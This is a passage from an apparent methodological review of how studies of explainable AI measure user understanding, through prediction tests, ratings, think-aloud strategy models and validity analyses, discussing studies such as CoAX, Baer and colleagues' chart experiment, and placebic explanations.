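Factual quizzes usually test whether users know which inputs the model uses or how changing one affects the output. Rong and colleagues also describe failure prediction, where users say whether the model got a case right. If the model is right about 85% of applicants, a user who always answers "right" scores 85%.

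Ranking tests are easy to overrate because users can get some answers right by guessing. Someone who picks three of ten inputs at random will name 0.9 of the true top three on average, so one correct answer out of three is weak evidence of understanding.

Descriptions in users' own words are hard to get right by guessing, but they are hard to mark. A coder has to decide whether "it looks at missed payments" is a full answer, a partial answer or a lucky guess. Baer and colleagues acknowledge that users may earn credit for briefly mentioning the right pattern without fully understanding it.

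### Right answers without understanding

People who know the subject can often predict the outputs of a model they have never seen. Suppose a loan officer correctly tells good borrowers from bad ones 80% of the time, and the model does so 85% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 71% of applications. She would therefore score 71% on forward simulation by giving her own judgments, while knowing nothing about the model.

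Hase and Bansal prevented this by choosing test cases so that the model was wrong on half of them. The loan officer's expected score would then fall to 0.80 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 50%. They also included equal numbers of positive and negative outputs, so nobody could succeed by always giving the more common answer. This made the test unrepresentative. Their film review model was right about 81% of the time, but a user who had correctly learned that it was usually right got no credit.

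With images, people can also learn to predict a model's classifications by looking at examples. Colin and colleagues tested saliency maps, which are heatmaps of the parts of an image that influenced the model. They recruited 1,150 people and analysed data from about 240 in each of three tasks. Participants studied five images with the model's classifications, predicted its output for seven new images, and repeated this twice with further images. While studying, six groups each saw a different kind of heatmap, one saw none, and one saw a map unrelated to the model.

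In one task, the model was supposed to tell huskies from wolves but relied on the background, such as snow or grass. Participants without heatmaps predicted 62% of its outputs, compared with 82% for those who saw the most useful kind. In another task, the model sorted leaves from two plant families that Colin and colleagues had chosen because leaf shape did not distinguish them. Participants without heatmaps still averaged 75%, and the best groups with heatmaps reached 85%. If the study had included only people with heatmaps, the explanations would have seemed responsible for the 85%, although participants could achieve most of that accuracy by looking at the leaves alone.

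The third task used two species of fox, and no heatmap helped participants. Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps show which parts of an image influenced the model but not which features it detected there. For example, a user may learn that the ears mattered but not whether the model was detecting pointed or rounded ones. If so, the low scores reflect a limit of the heatmaps that participants could not overcome by studying them harder.

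The most direct shortcut for users is to read the answer off the explanation. Hase and Bansal note that LIME, a feature attribution method, displays a predicted probability that usually gives away the model's output. An explanation that only encoded the output would give users perfect scores but teach them nothing about how the model works. Colin and colleagues therefore hid the heatmaps during the test, and Hase and Bansal's forward test used cases that users had not seen explained.

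Some researchers replace participants with language models to save money, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports that these simulated users can complete the test without using the explanation.

### Wrong answers from people who understand

Forgetting is probably the most common reason. Hase and Bansal did not let students look back at the examples while predicting, and some said they had trouble remembering what they had learned. To avoid this problem, Colin and colleagues let participants consult the training images during the test. Whether this makes the test fair depends on the claim it is meant to support. A loan officer can consult the manual while she works, but an applicant may have to remember the notice when she applies again a year later.

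Users' answers also depend on their arithmetic, memory and vocabulary. In a first study for *Rules or Weights?*, one participant knew how to combine the inputs but found the exact calculation too hard when the total was close to the threshold. Another remembered the structure of a rule but compared the input with 0.56 instead of 0.72. Students who tried an early version of another test, about diabetes, searched online for the medical terms or guessed.

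Some tests mark users wrong for correctly applying an explanation when it disagrees with the AI. In *Rules or Weights?*, the explanations agreed with the AI on 90% of the test cases, so a participant who understood and applied her explanation perfectly would have scored only 90%.

Test items can also be strange. Hase and Bansal's program for altering reviews produced sentences such as "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events." The model classified this one as negative, and 7 of the 13 answers given after explanations were correct. A user might know which words matter in real reviews but not know how the model treats "devoid events".

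### How users arrive at their predictions

Two studies from 2026 examined how participants arrived at their answers. The first, *CoAX* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), asked 20 undergraduates to think aloud while predicting a model's output. Participants saw no explanation, a chart of each input's importance, or a feature attribution chart that also showed which output each input favoured.

With the attribution chart, participants all used roughly the same strategy: they added up the bars on each side and chose the larger total. With the importance chart, their strategies varied. Some recalled earlier cases that had similar values on the most important inputs. Others worked out which way each input pointed and weighed them up. A few looked only at the pattern of bars and ignored the values of the inputs, which cannot work well because an input's importance depends on its value. Some found the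 explanation confusing and went back to watching a few inputs that seemed to matter.

The researchers turned these strategies into computer models of a user who remembers earlier cases imperfectly. They collected 72 test predictions from each of 335 people online, who judged wines, forests or incomes, and hid the explanation in half of the test trials. They then looked for the strategy that best matched each person's answers.

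When the importance chart was visible, a strategy that ignored it was the best match in 22–35% of sessions, depending on the task. Random answering was the best match for 14.2% of participants. The other participants all matched the adding strategy when the attribution chart was visible, but only 32–65% still did when it was hidden. A high score with the chart visible is therefore mostly evidence that people can compare bars. Someone could get that score without knowing whether the model rates wines with more alcohol higher or lower.

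The models describe people's answers fairly well. With the attribution chart, CoAX typically assigned a probability of about 73% to the answer a person chose, compared with 65% for the best of three standard machine learning models. However, CoAX has more adjustable parameters. On a measure that penalises these, it did slightly better than the standard models without explanations and with the importance chart, but worse than two of the three with the attribution chart. The average scores of its simulated users correlated 0.99 with those of real participants, which is less impressive because the researchers had fitted the simulation to the same people.

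*Rules or Weights?* compared a list of weights for each input with a decision tree, which is a branching set of rules such as "if alcohol is above 11, go right". Twenty-four students thought aloud, and 340 people then completed 40 forward predictions and 40 edits online. Each saw weights, a tree or a mixture.

Participants given the tree correctly predicted 78.7% of the mushroom classifications when they could see it and 63.9% when it was hidden. Participants given weights did about equally well either way. If researchers had tested only with the explanation visible, they would have concluded that the tree was better for mushrooms (78.7% against 65.6% for the weights) and missed that people had trouble remembering it.

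This model also selects a strategy by weighing the probability of a correct answer against the time it takes. Across 12 combinations of task and explanation, its average scores correlated 0.91 with people's scores on forward simulation and 0.72 on editing. According to the model, people shown trees repeated an earlier change in about 43% of their edits. That was the least accurate strategy, but it sometimes worked, so some successful edits probably involved no reasoning about the case.

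In both studies, the researchers inferred participants' strategies from patterns of answers, using models that could find only the strategies they had included. They also excluded 165 people from the online part of the first study and 300 from the second study for failing a comprehension check. Applicants who receive a notice from their bank do not take such a check, so they may ignore or misread explanations more often than these participants did.

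### Asking the system questions

In *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-Based xAI Systems* (2024), Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues tried to separate what people learn about a model from what they already assume. Participants first guessed whether each of ten people earned more than $50,000 a year. In the learning phase, they predicted the model's output for ten altered cases. After each prediction, they saw the model's answer with an explanation, then predicted its output for a slightly different case. Finally, they predicted the model's output for the original ten people, without help.

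One group received all the explanations in a written report. The other clicked on questions, such as which attributes had the biggest impact, and a chatbot answered. The two groups did about equally well on the opening test, but the chatbot group did better on the final one (p = 0.004). Based on the published statistics, a random member of the chatbot group would outscore a random member of the report group about 65% of the time. The two groups' ratings of their own understanding did not differ significantly.

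Within the chatbot group, people who asked more questions about individual inputs scored higher (r = 0.51). These questions may have helped, or more motivated participants may have both asked more and learned more. Both the best and worst performers rated one such question, about what happens when a single input changes, least useful, although the best performers asked it more often.

The opening test controls well for domain knowledge, but it differs slightly from the final one. Mindlin and colleagues marked the opening answers against people's actual incomes and the final answers against the model's output. A participant could therefore improve her score without learning anything if the model's mistakes matched her own.

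The scores were calculated with the simplest version of item response theory, a family of models that account for the difficulty of each question. If everyone answers the same ten questions, this version ranks people exactly as counting their correct answers would, so using it probably made little difference here.

The exclusions are a bigger concern. Mindlin and colleagues recruited 200 people but analysed only 107. As an attention check, they added a meaningless input called "Work Life Balance", which the explanations always listed as least important, and excluded anyone who cited it as a reason in the final test. Some of these people were no doubt inattentive. Others may have sincerely misunderstood the model, and they should have received low scores instead of being excluded. If one format produced more of these misunderstandings than the other, the exclusions would also distort the comparison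 between formats.

### Predictions and real decisions

In practice, users can see an AI's output and have to decide whether to follow it, so they seldom need to predict it. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether results from prediction tasks carry over to such decisions.

Participants in two experiments saw 24 photos of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether each meal contained more than a certain percentage of fat. The AI explained its judgement with either photos of similar meals or a list of ingredients it had recognised. In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. In the other, 102 people judged the meals themselves, and 65 of them were given both the AI's answer and an explanation.

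People's preferences reversed between the experiments. Of those who predicted the AI's answer, 62% preferred the AI that showed similar meals, while 63% of those who made their own decisions with explanations preferred the AI that listed ingredients. Buçinca and colleagues think this is because people have to study the explanation to predict the AI's answer, but can skip it and accept the AI's answer when making a decision.

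The results for accuracy differed less. Participants correctly predicted 64% of the AI's answers with either kind of explanation. Overall accuracy in the decision task was also about the same for both, and the groups differed only when the AI was wrong. In those cases, people who saw similar meals were right 63% of the time, compared with 48% for those who saw ingredients, a difference the prediction task had not shown.

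It may also have been a poor prediction task. Buçinca and colleagues told participants the true fat content of each meal, and the AI was right 75% of the time. Someone who ignored the explanations and always gave the true answer would have scored about 75%, well above the participants' 64%. The experiment is good evidence that preferences in a prediction task can mislead, but weaker evidence that a well-designed prediction test would fail to identify the explanation that helps people catch mistakes.

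Buçinca and colleagues also asked 11 people to think aloud while making the decisions. Eight preferred the AI that showed similar meals, as people in the prediction experiment had. The researchers suspect that talking about the explanations made them pay more attention, although such a small group, mostly graduate students, may have differed for other reasons. If the researchers are right, the students who thought aloud in the two 2026 studies may also have reasoned more carefully than users normally do. Those studies partly guard against this because their online participants answered silently.

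### How much a correct prediction proves

Colin and colleagues defend prediction tests on behavioural grounds, arguing that people understand the rules a model uses if they can apply them to predict its output correctly. In these tests, users don't have to judge their own understanding, and liking an explanation does not raise their score. Baer and colleagues call prediction a minimal requirement because an explanation that doesn't help people predict the AI in a controlled setting is unlikely to help them make better decisions in practice.

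Critics usually object that prediction is only one of the abilities that make up understanding. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, some participants who predicted accurately named the wrong rule. This limits what researchers can conclude from a high score, but the test is still worth using. Researchers who want to claim that applicants know what to change can add an editing task.

A more serious objection is that a low score may not show a lack of understanding. Rong and colleagues cite an argument by the computer scientist Zachary Lipton that prediction is a reasonable measure only if the model is simple enough for a person to grasp. A chess coach may understand why a program gives weight to control of the centre and still be unable to predict its next move. The models in *CoAX* had five inputs and those in *Rules or Weights?* had six, so failure to predict them after some practice is fairly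 good evidence that a user's understanding is incomplete. Even an expert might fail to predict a model with thousands of interacting inputs. Simpler questions about which inputs matter, or what happens when one changes, would reveal more about what she understands.

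## Studies that gave the same people several measures

Researchers have to give the same people several measures to find out whether ratings of understanding agree with test results, and whether either differs from trust and satisfaction. Few of the studies that Rong and colleagues reviewed combined ratings with tests.

### Ratings and predictions in one experiment

Some of the clearest evidence comes from an experiment by Baer and colleagues, in which people predicted an AI's classifications of highlighted line charts. The AI was not real, so the researchers knew exactly what participants had to learn. They built each chart from a randomly wandering line and added a peak for class A or a valley for class B at a random position. The line had similar bumps of its own, so participants needed the highlight to find the one that mattered. The highlight overlapped the right region by 100%, 85%,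 70% or 55%, with a different level for each of the four groups. Even at 100%, it showed only where to look, and participants still had to work out that peaks meant class A and valleys meant class B.

After the 20 test predictions, participants described in their own words the pattern they thought the AI used. They then rated five statements adapted from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, including one about understanding how the AI works.

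| Overlap of the highlight | People | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Named the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 0.690 | 0.237 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 0.625 | 0.179 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 0.544 | 0.131 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 0.525 | 0.125 | 2 |

The difference in accuracy between the top two groups could be due to chance, but the drop in accuracy between 85% and 70% overlap was significant. Moving the highlight further away made little difference after that, because people's accuracy was already close to the 0.5 they would get by guessing.

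On average across the groups, the five ratings correlated between 0.65 and 0.83 with each other but at most 0.24 with accuracy. This clearly fails Campbell and Fiske's standards, because the rating of understanding agreed far better with ratings of other qualities, such as completeness, than with a test of understanding.

The correlations behind this average differed between groups. With fully accurate highlights, the ratings correlated 0.28 to 0.43 with accuracy. In the other groups most correlations were close to zero, although those for helpfulness ratings were 0.25 at 85% overlap and 0.22 at 55%. Baer and colleagues suggest that ratings may be informative about understanding only when explanations are correct. If so, a bank could not use ratings to find out whether its notices mislead people, because ratings would not reflect understanding when the notices were incorrect.

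### How much of the disagreement could be noise

Guessing could also explain this result. When nearly everyone is guessing, most of the differences between their scores are due to luck, and ratings can't correlate with luck. How much this matters depends on the reliability of the prediction test in each group. The reliability estimates below are our own, calculated from the published means and standard deviations.

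Kuder-Richardson formula 21 is a shortcut for Cronbach's alpha on tests with right and wrong answers:

reliability = k / (k − 1) × (1 − M × (k − M) / (k × s²))

Here k is the number of questions, and M and s² are the mean and variance of the number of correct answers. The term M × (k − M) / k is the variance that luck alone would produce if everyone had the same chance of getting each question right. In the group with fully accurate highlights, the mean was 13.8 out of 20 and the variance was 22.5. Luck accounts for 13.8 × 6.2 / 20 = 4.3 of that variance, so reliability is 20/19 × (1 − 4.3/22.5), or about 0.85. In the 55% group, the mean was 10.5 and the variance was 6.25. Luck accounts for 5.0 of that variance, so reliability is about 0.21.

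The formula assumes that all questions are equally difficult, that they measure the same thing equally well, and that errors on different questions are unrelated. If difficulty varies, the formula's estimate is too low, though usually not by much. For example, if the share of people answering correctly varied between trials with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the estimate for the 70% group would rise from 0.29 to 0.32.

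We can run the correction for attenuation in reverse to find the correlation we should expect from measures this noisy. We assume that a single rating has a reliability of 0.7, which is plausible because the ratings correlated with each other at about that level. We also assume that, without noise, ratings and accuracy would correlate 0.5 in every group. This is a reasonable guess because correcting the reported correlations in the group with accurate highlights gives values between 0.36 and 0.56.

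| Overlap of the highlight | Estimated reliability of accuracy | Expected correlation | Reported correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.85 | 0.39 | 0.28 to 0.43 |
| 85% | 0.67 | 0.34 | Near zero for most ratings |
| 70% | 0.29 | 0.23 | Near zero |
| 55% | 0.21 | 0.19 | Near zero for most ratings |

In the two lowest groups, noise could hide a real correlation. With 50 people, a correlation of zero has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.28 to 0.28, which includes both 0.23 and 0.19. The ratings may have stopped tracking understanding in these groups, or they may have tracked it as well as before but the test was too noisy to show it.

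Noise is a weaker explanation for the results at 85% overlap, because the expected correlation of 0.34 lies outside the interval around zero. The expected correlation would still be 0.30 if the test's reliability in that group were only 0.50, roughly the lowest value consistent with the data. However, the correlation was 0.35 in one group of 51 people and zero in another, and chance would produce a difference that large about 7% of the time. It is therefore reasonable to hypothesize that ratings work only for correct explanations, but testing this needs a larger study.

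A better test might not have helped much in the lowest group, because people in it hardly differed in understanding. Their scores had a standard deviation of 0.125, compared with about 0.112 if all 48 people had guessed on every trial.

Yet 37% of that group agreed that they understood how the AI worked. In the 70% group, where accuracy was almost as low, 40% agreed, and in the group with accurate highlights, 59% did. Nobody in the two lowest groups predicted more than 75% of the classifications correctly. A correlation cannot reveal this kind of error, because it stays the same if everyone's rating is too high by the same amount. These ratings were not right on average, as they would need to be for a bank that wants to know what share of applicants understand a notice.

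Baer and colleagues also divided the group with accurate highlights into people who scored at least 0.8 and people who scored less. Ratings correlated 0.21 to 0.33 with accuracy among the high scorers and −0.15 to 0.10 among the rest. Ratings may be informative only for people who have understood, but the two subgroups had just 23 and 28 members, and dividing people by score removes much of the variation that a correlation depends on. Scores in the whole group formed two clusters, one near chance and one well above it, so a model with two types of user might describe them better than a single scale.

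### Predicting the AI and naming its rule

The written descriptions can be used to check the prediction test without relying on ratings. Two coders marked a description as correct if it mentioned local peaks or valleys, and as incorrect if it named something else, such as the overall trend. They agreed on 173 of the 200 answers before discussing the rest.

With fully accurate highlights, 23 people scored at least 0.8, but only 12 of them named the right rule. Nine named a wrong rule and two reported no pattern. Agreement was much better in the other direction, as 12 of the 14 people who named the right rule scored at least 0.8.

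Treating both results as pass or fail gives a correlation of 0.50, somewhat higher than the correlations between ratings and accuracy in the same group. This figure understates their agreement, because fewer people named the rule than predicted well, which limited the correlation to at most 0.68. The two tests therefore agree moderately well, although neither could replace the other.

People who predicted well but named the wrong rule may have learned to respond to the shape under the highlight without being able to say what they were doing. In Buschmeier and colleagues' terms, this would be enabledness without comprehension. Alternatively, these people may have understood the rule but described it badly, because most people have little practice describing the shape of a wandering line.

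The agreement was worse at 85% overlap, where 17 people named the rule but only eight of them scored at least 0.8. This may be partly because a displaced highlight sometimes covers the wrong piece of the line, so a person who knows the rule can still apply it to the wrong place. The coding could also mark a participant wrong for accurately describing what an inaccurate highlight showed her, because that wasn't what determined the class. She would have understood the explanation but misunderstood the AI. She might well rate the explanation highly, and it would be hard to call that rating mistaken.

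Another 23 people, spread over all four groups, wrote only about the highlights and mentioned no feature of the line. Some of them may never have realised they were supposed to look underneath.

### When understanding and satisfaction get the same rating

The five ratings in this experiment were highly correlated, so users may not distinguish understanding from other good qualities when they fill in a questionnaire. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, tested this possibility more thoroughly than most. They showed 166 online shoppers six product reviews that an AI had labelled fake or genuine. Each review came with two explanations side by side: a written list of reasons, and the review's text with influential words highlighted.

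After each review, participants compared the explanations on 13 statements. Three statements were about understandability, and two each were about satisfaction, trust, decision support, persuasiveness and cognitive load (mental effort). Participants chose from five answers, ranging from "much better" for the written explanation to "much better" for the highlighting.

The understandability statements had an alpha of 0.88, and every other set reached at least 0.71. Many researchers stop there, but these also ran a factor analysis and reported the correlations between the factors, which exclude random error. Understandability correlated 0.99 with satisfaction, 0.97 with trust, 0.95 with decision support and 0.87 with persuasiveness. Only cognitive load was clearly separate, at 0.33. From the alphas alone, readers would have assumed that the study had six good measures of six different things.

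The three items on understandability and the two on satisfaction fail both of the usual checks on discriminant validity, so statistically they measure the same thing. The average variance extracted for the understandability items is 0.71, below the factor's squared correlation with satisfaction, which is 0.98. The heterotrait-monotrait ratio is 0.99, far above the usual limit.

Naveed and colleagues attribute the overlap to halo effects, in which an overall impression influences every specific judgement. Someone who dislikes the highlighting might mark it down on understandability, trust and everything else without considering each separately. Participants had to make 78 of these comparisons, which probably encouraged them to pick a favourite and keep choosing it.

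The comparative format may also have made the overlap worse. Each answer records a preference between two explanations, so anything that makes one of them more attractive overall can move all the answers together. The explanations here differed in almost every respect. One gave reasons in sentences, and the other coloured some words without saying why. People rating a single explanation might call it clear but unsatisfying. The correlation of 0.99 therefore shows only that these participants did not separate the two qualities when choosing between these explanations.

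The two statements measuring cognitive load were that an explanation was more mentally demanding to understand and that it took more effort to make sense of. Both are close to the opposite of being easier to understand, so we would expect cognitive load, once its scores are reversed, to correlate strongly with understandability. But that correlation was much weaker than the one between understandability and trust, which are supposed to be different constructs.

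One possible reason is that the written explanations were clear but long, and some participants complained about the length. Another is that choosing an explanation counted in its favour in the other 11 statements but against it in these two. Participants who missed the change would have contradicted their other answers, which would lower the correlation. If some did, the analysis separated statements partly by the direction of their wording, and cognitive load looks more distinct than it is.

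The researchers pooled each person's answers to the six reviews into 996 ratings and tested them as if they were independent. Six ratings from one person contain less information than six ratings from different people, so the published confidence intervals are too narrow. The main result, that participants preferred the written explanations, still holds. Even if everyone had given the same answers all six times, the test statistic for understandability would fall from 41 to about 17, which is still too large to attribute to chance. The pooling matters more for the correlations if the factor analysis used the same pool, because they would then mix differences between people with differences between reviews. Particularly bad highlighting of one review could lower the ratings of every quality, even among people who distinguish the qualities well.

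Despite the overlap, Naveed and colleagues kept the six constructs separate in their analysis. They argue that each set of statements was reliable and that earlier research treats the constructs as conceptually different and useful for designers. They also warn that differences between the constructs are provisional. Reliability is weak evidence that the constructs differ, because two copies of the same questionnaire would be equally reliable. The second argument is stronger, since designers do need to know whether users are confused or merely dissatisfied, but meeting that need requires statements that measure confusion and dissatisfaction separately. Until those are developed, it would be safer to report one score for overall preference and perhaps another for effort.

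Even a distinct understandability score would not have shown that users understood the AI. A chatbot wrote the reasons from a prompt asking for a convincing explanation. The researchers had based an earlier prompt on how ten interviewed people judge reviews, and they chose not to try to reproduce the classifier's internal logic. Participants still rated these explanations higher for understandability, although one of the measure's three statements was about making the AI's decision process more transparent.

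### What each measure goes along with

When two measures are supposed to capture the same thing, researchers can also check whether they relate to other variables in the same way. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* contains the figures for such a check. In that study, 306 people judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with an AI's advice. A control group of 61 got the advice without explanations, and the others could explore explanations through a dashboard or one of three chatbots.

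Those 245 people rated whether the explanations had improved their understanding of the influential inputs. The table shows how four other variables correlated with this rating and with the test that compared the three inputs each person named with SHAP's ranking.

| | Rated understanding of the inputs | Tested understanding of the inputs |
|---|---|---|
| General tendency to trust automation | 0.34 | 0.11 |
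| Accuracy of the loan decisions | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| Agreement with the AI's advice | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Keeping a correct answer when the AI was wrong | −0.29 | −0.30 |

People who tend to trust automation rated their understanding higher, but these ratings had almost no relation to how well they judged the loans. Test scores were related to how well people judged the loans, but had almost no relation to their tendency to trust automation. Two measures of one construct should not differ this much. The study's other two ratings of understanding, of the system as a whole and of learning over the session, also correlated only weakly with accuracy (0.11 and 0.08).

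The test also has problems as a measure of understanding, because the researchers asked participants which inputs had most influenced *their own* decision rather than the AI's. A loan officer who knew exactly which inputs the AI relied on, but thought they were the wrong ones, would name others and get a low score. Someone who accepted the AI's advice and adopted its reasons would get a high one. This may be why the test correlated so strongly with agreement, and why people with high scores were more likely to give up a correct answer when the AI was wrong.

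Following the AI also improved people's accuracy. The AI was correct on seven of the ten applications, while people working alone in a pilot study were correct on six. The correlation of 0.33 between test scores and accuracy could therefore arise because both increase when people follow the AI.

Accuracy scores had a mean of 6.45 out of 10 and a standard deviation of 1.1, for which Kuder-Richardson formula 21 gives a reliability of about −1. A reliability cannot be negative, so the formula's assumptions do not hold here. The questions were far from equally difficult, because people who followed the AI got seven right and three wrong. Relying more on the AI improved their score on some applications and lowered it on others, so the total is a poor measure of how good anyone was at judging loans.

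One of the chatbots used a large language model to answer free-form questions. People who used it scored significantly lower on the test than those with the dashboard or the simpler chatbots, which offered fixed questions, but they rated the explanations about as useful and clear as the other groups did. If the test is valid, the ratings failed to reflect a real drop in understanding. There are two reasons for caution. The researchers added this group in a follow-up, so people were not randomly assigned to it. They also consulted the SHAP explanations more often than users of the simpler chatbots, yet matched SHAP's ranking less well. The chatbot's fluent answers may have distracted them from the ranking, or they may have understood it and decided for their own reasons.

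### Disagreement between group averages

Another way to compare measures is to check whether they favour the same explanation. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of saliency map. Grad-CAM lays a coloured heatmap over the image, LIME picks out the important segments, and Guided Backpropagation produces something like a drawing of the important edges. The researchers analysed the answers of 166 technology graduates, each of whom saw only one kind of map.

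For each of 12 types of object, participants looked at three maps and estimated what percentage of images of that type the classifier got right. They also predicted which of six further images it would classify correctly. At the end, they rated their trust, and their satisfaction using eight statements from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. The researchers also scored the maps with seven mathematical metrics, three of which measured explanation correctness.

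The three types of measures gave different results. Ratings of satisfaction and trust did not differ significantly between the maps. Grad-CAM did best on the tests. Its users misjudged the classifier's accuracy by 18 percentage points on average, compared with 20 for Guided Backpropagation and 21 for LIME. Guided Backpropagation came first on four of the seven metrics.

The evidence that ratings and tests disagree is weaker than it seems. The maps ranked in the same order on average satisfaction as on the accuracy estimates, with Grad-CAM first and LIME last. Grad-CAM's advantage over LIME was roughly 0.6 standard deviations on the accuracy estimates and 0.2 on satisfaction, but the confidence interval for satisfaction extends to almost 0.6. The study found an effect on the accuracy estimates and could not rule out a similar effect on satisfaction. Showing that the measures disagree would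 require evidence that the two effects differ.

The tests may also have favoured Grad-CAM for a reason unrelated to understanding. Its heatmaps were laid over the original image, which was only faintly visible behind LIME's segments and missing from the drawings. Kares and colleagues acknowledge that this could have made the task easier, although they displayed the original image above every map.

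The metrics conflict more seriously, including with one another. "Deletion" blacks out the pixels the saliency map ranks highest and records how fast the classifier's confidence falls. "Insertion" adds the same pixels to a blurred image and records how fast the confidence rises. Both are supposed to measure the map's correctness, but Guided Backpropagation came first on deletion and last on insertion. This is a failure of convergent validity between two metrics that involve no users.

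Kares and colleagues also tested whether people estimated accuracy better for objects whose maps had better metrics. Of 21 tests, 12 were significant, seven of them in the unexpected direction. With Guided Backpropagation, for example, better deletion scores went with better estimates, while better scores on monotonicity, the remaining correctness metric, went with worse ones. The analysis accounted for differences between participants but not between objects. With only 12 objects, if people happened to misjudge the classifier's accuracy on two or three unusual ones, any metric with extreme values for those objects would appear to matter. This may explain why so many results were significant in opposite directions.

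All these comparisons are between groups or objects, so they cannot show whether the people who felt most satisfied also did best. Average satisfaction and average ability could each be the same in every group, and the two could still correlate strongly among the people within a group. The only hint about individuals is that 96% of participants agreed after the instructions that they had a good understanding of how to use the maps, but participants then misjudged 37–40% of the images.

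### What a full matrix would add

None of these studies measured each of several constructs with more than one method. Naveed and colleagues measured six constructs but used only one method. Baer and colleagues measured understanding in three ways but used only ratings to measure the explanation's other qualities.

The conversational loan study comes closest to a full matrix of correlations between rated understanding, tested understanding, rated trust and observed trust, because it measured trust with both a questionnaire and behaviour. Its two correlation tables supply three of the six values needed. If agreement with the AI's advice counts as observed trust, it correlated 0.25 with rated trust, 0.25 with rated understanding and 0.47 with tested understanding. The correlation between the two measures of trust should have been the highest of the three, but observed trust correlated more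 strongly with tested understanding. The three missing values include those most informative about understanding, such as the correlation between rated and tested understanding.

A complete study of the loan model could use three constructs and three methods, as in this design.

| | Questionnaire | Task | Interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the model | She rates how well she knows what the model does | She predicts its decisions on new applications | Coders compare her description with the model's rule |
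| Trust in the model | She rates how far she would rely on it | She decides whether to follow its advice against her own first judgement | Coders judge which decisions she would leave to it |
| Satisfaction with the notice | She rates the notice | She chooses which of several formats to receive next time | Coders count her complaints and praise |

The nine measures would yield 36 correlations. Nine would be between measures of the same construct, nine between different constructs measured the same way, and 18 between measures that share neither construct nor method. The researchers could use these to work out how much of a correlation like the 0.99 between understandability and satisfaction is method variance. If the two constructs correlate strongly whatever the method, people who understand the model really are more satisfied, and a designer can worry less about telling the two apart.

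With three constructs, the researchers could also make the last of Campbell and Fiske's comparisons, which is whether the constructs correlate in the same pattern under each method. Understanding might go with trust in questionnaires, for example, while in tasks the people who understand the model best might overrule it most. Researchers who collected only ratings would miss that difference.

The researchers would have to calculate the matrix separately for each version of the notice. An accurate notice may raise both ratings and prediction scores, as accurate highlights did in Baer and colleagues' study. Pooling people who received accurate and inaccurate notices would then make the two measures correlate, even if neither distinguished readers who understood a notice from readers of the same notice who didn't. The researchers should also report the reliability of every measure in every group.

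Such a study would need many participants. Suppose a rating of understanding correlates 0.35 with the prediction test and 0.20 with observed trust, and the test and observed trust correlate 0.30 with each other. The researchers would need about 440 people for each version of the notice to have an 80% chance of detecting that the rating correlates more strongly with the test than with observed trust. The largest of the four studies had 306 participants, divided among five groups.

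## Experiments that change the explanation and see which scores move

Researchers can learn what a score responds to by writing several versions of an explanation, randomly assigning people to them, and comparing the scores. A score that measures understanding of the AI should rise when the explanation conveys more about the AI, but not when the text only becomes longer, smoother or friendlier. Such experiments come closest to what Borsboom and colleagues ask of a validation study, because the researchers manipulate the supposed cause of the score.

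### Separating information from appeal

Many studies change information and appeal together. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, participants saw charts with and without text written by a language model. The text gave them information about how to read the colours. But the prompt also asked the language model to mention accuracy improvements, so the text beside a heatmap of a circuit board ended with the claim that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82% to 93%. Of the study's seven charts, this heatmap gained most from its text, with ratings of "I understand how the model works" rising by 0.53 points out of 5. Some of that rise may have come from the appeal of the accuracy claim. The researchers accept that their results fit either better understanding or an illusion of it.

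A test that separates the effects of information and appeal needs all four combinations of the two. The table shows them for the loan notice, with invented averages for a rating of understanding (1 to 5) and a prediction test (out of 20).

| | Plain wording | Appealing wording |
|---|---|---|
| Little information | "Refused. The application did not meet our criteria." Rating 2.5, test 10.0 | "Thank you for applying. We looked carefully at your details, but because they did not meet our criteria, we can't offer you a loan this time." Rating 3.4, test 10.1 |
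| More information | "Refused. Missed payments: +3 risk. Short credit history combined with heavy credit use: +4 risk." Rating 2.9, test 13.0 | "Thank you for applying. Missed payments added 3 points to your risk score. Your short credit history and heavy credit use together added 4." Rating 3.8, test 14.1 |

Here information raises the rating by 0.4 points and appeal raises it by 0.9, so the rating mostly measures appeal. Information raises the test score by 3.5 points and appeal raises it by 0.6.

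That 0.6 doesn't count against the test, because nearly all of it comes from the bottom row, where friendlier wording may have helped people take in the facts. The top row is a better place to look for a flaw. There is almost nothing to understand there, so appealing wording can't improve anyone's understanding of the model, and any rise in the score must have another cause.

Some researchers have varied mainly the length of an explanation or mainly the information in it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), people judged answers from language models that came with shorter or longer explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* is closer to a test of information. It compared explanations that give one changed value that would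 alter the AI's output with explanations that give a range of such values. Compared with no explanation, only the ranges clearly improved people's tested understanding of the model.

### Placebic explanations

A placebic explanation has the form of an explanation but contains no useful information. The term comes from a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues, in which a researcher asked people at a library photocopier to let her go first. When she had only a few pages to copy, 60% agreed if she gave no reason, 94% if she said she was in a rush, and 93% if she said "because I have to make copies".

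*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tried the same idea with a mock-up of a nutrition app. Thirty people with a background in IT used it to plan meals for their mother. Ten saw no explanations, and ten saw placebic ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The other ten read how the app used the mother's age, weight and height, and how certain each recommendation was.

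Eight people given placebic explanations agreed that they had understood how the app processed the data, compared with six given real ones and two given none. However, four people given real explanations agreed strongly, and nobody given placebic ones did. When the app recommended salad for lunch, four people in each group with explanations chose it, and nobody in the group without them did.

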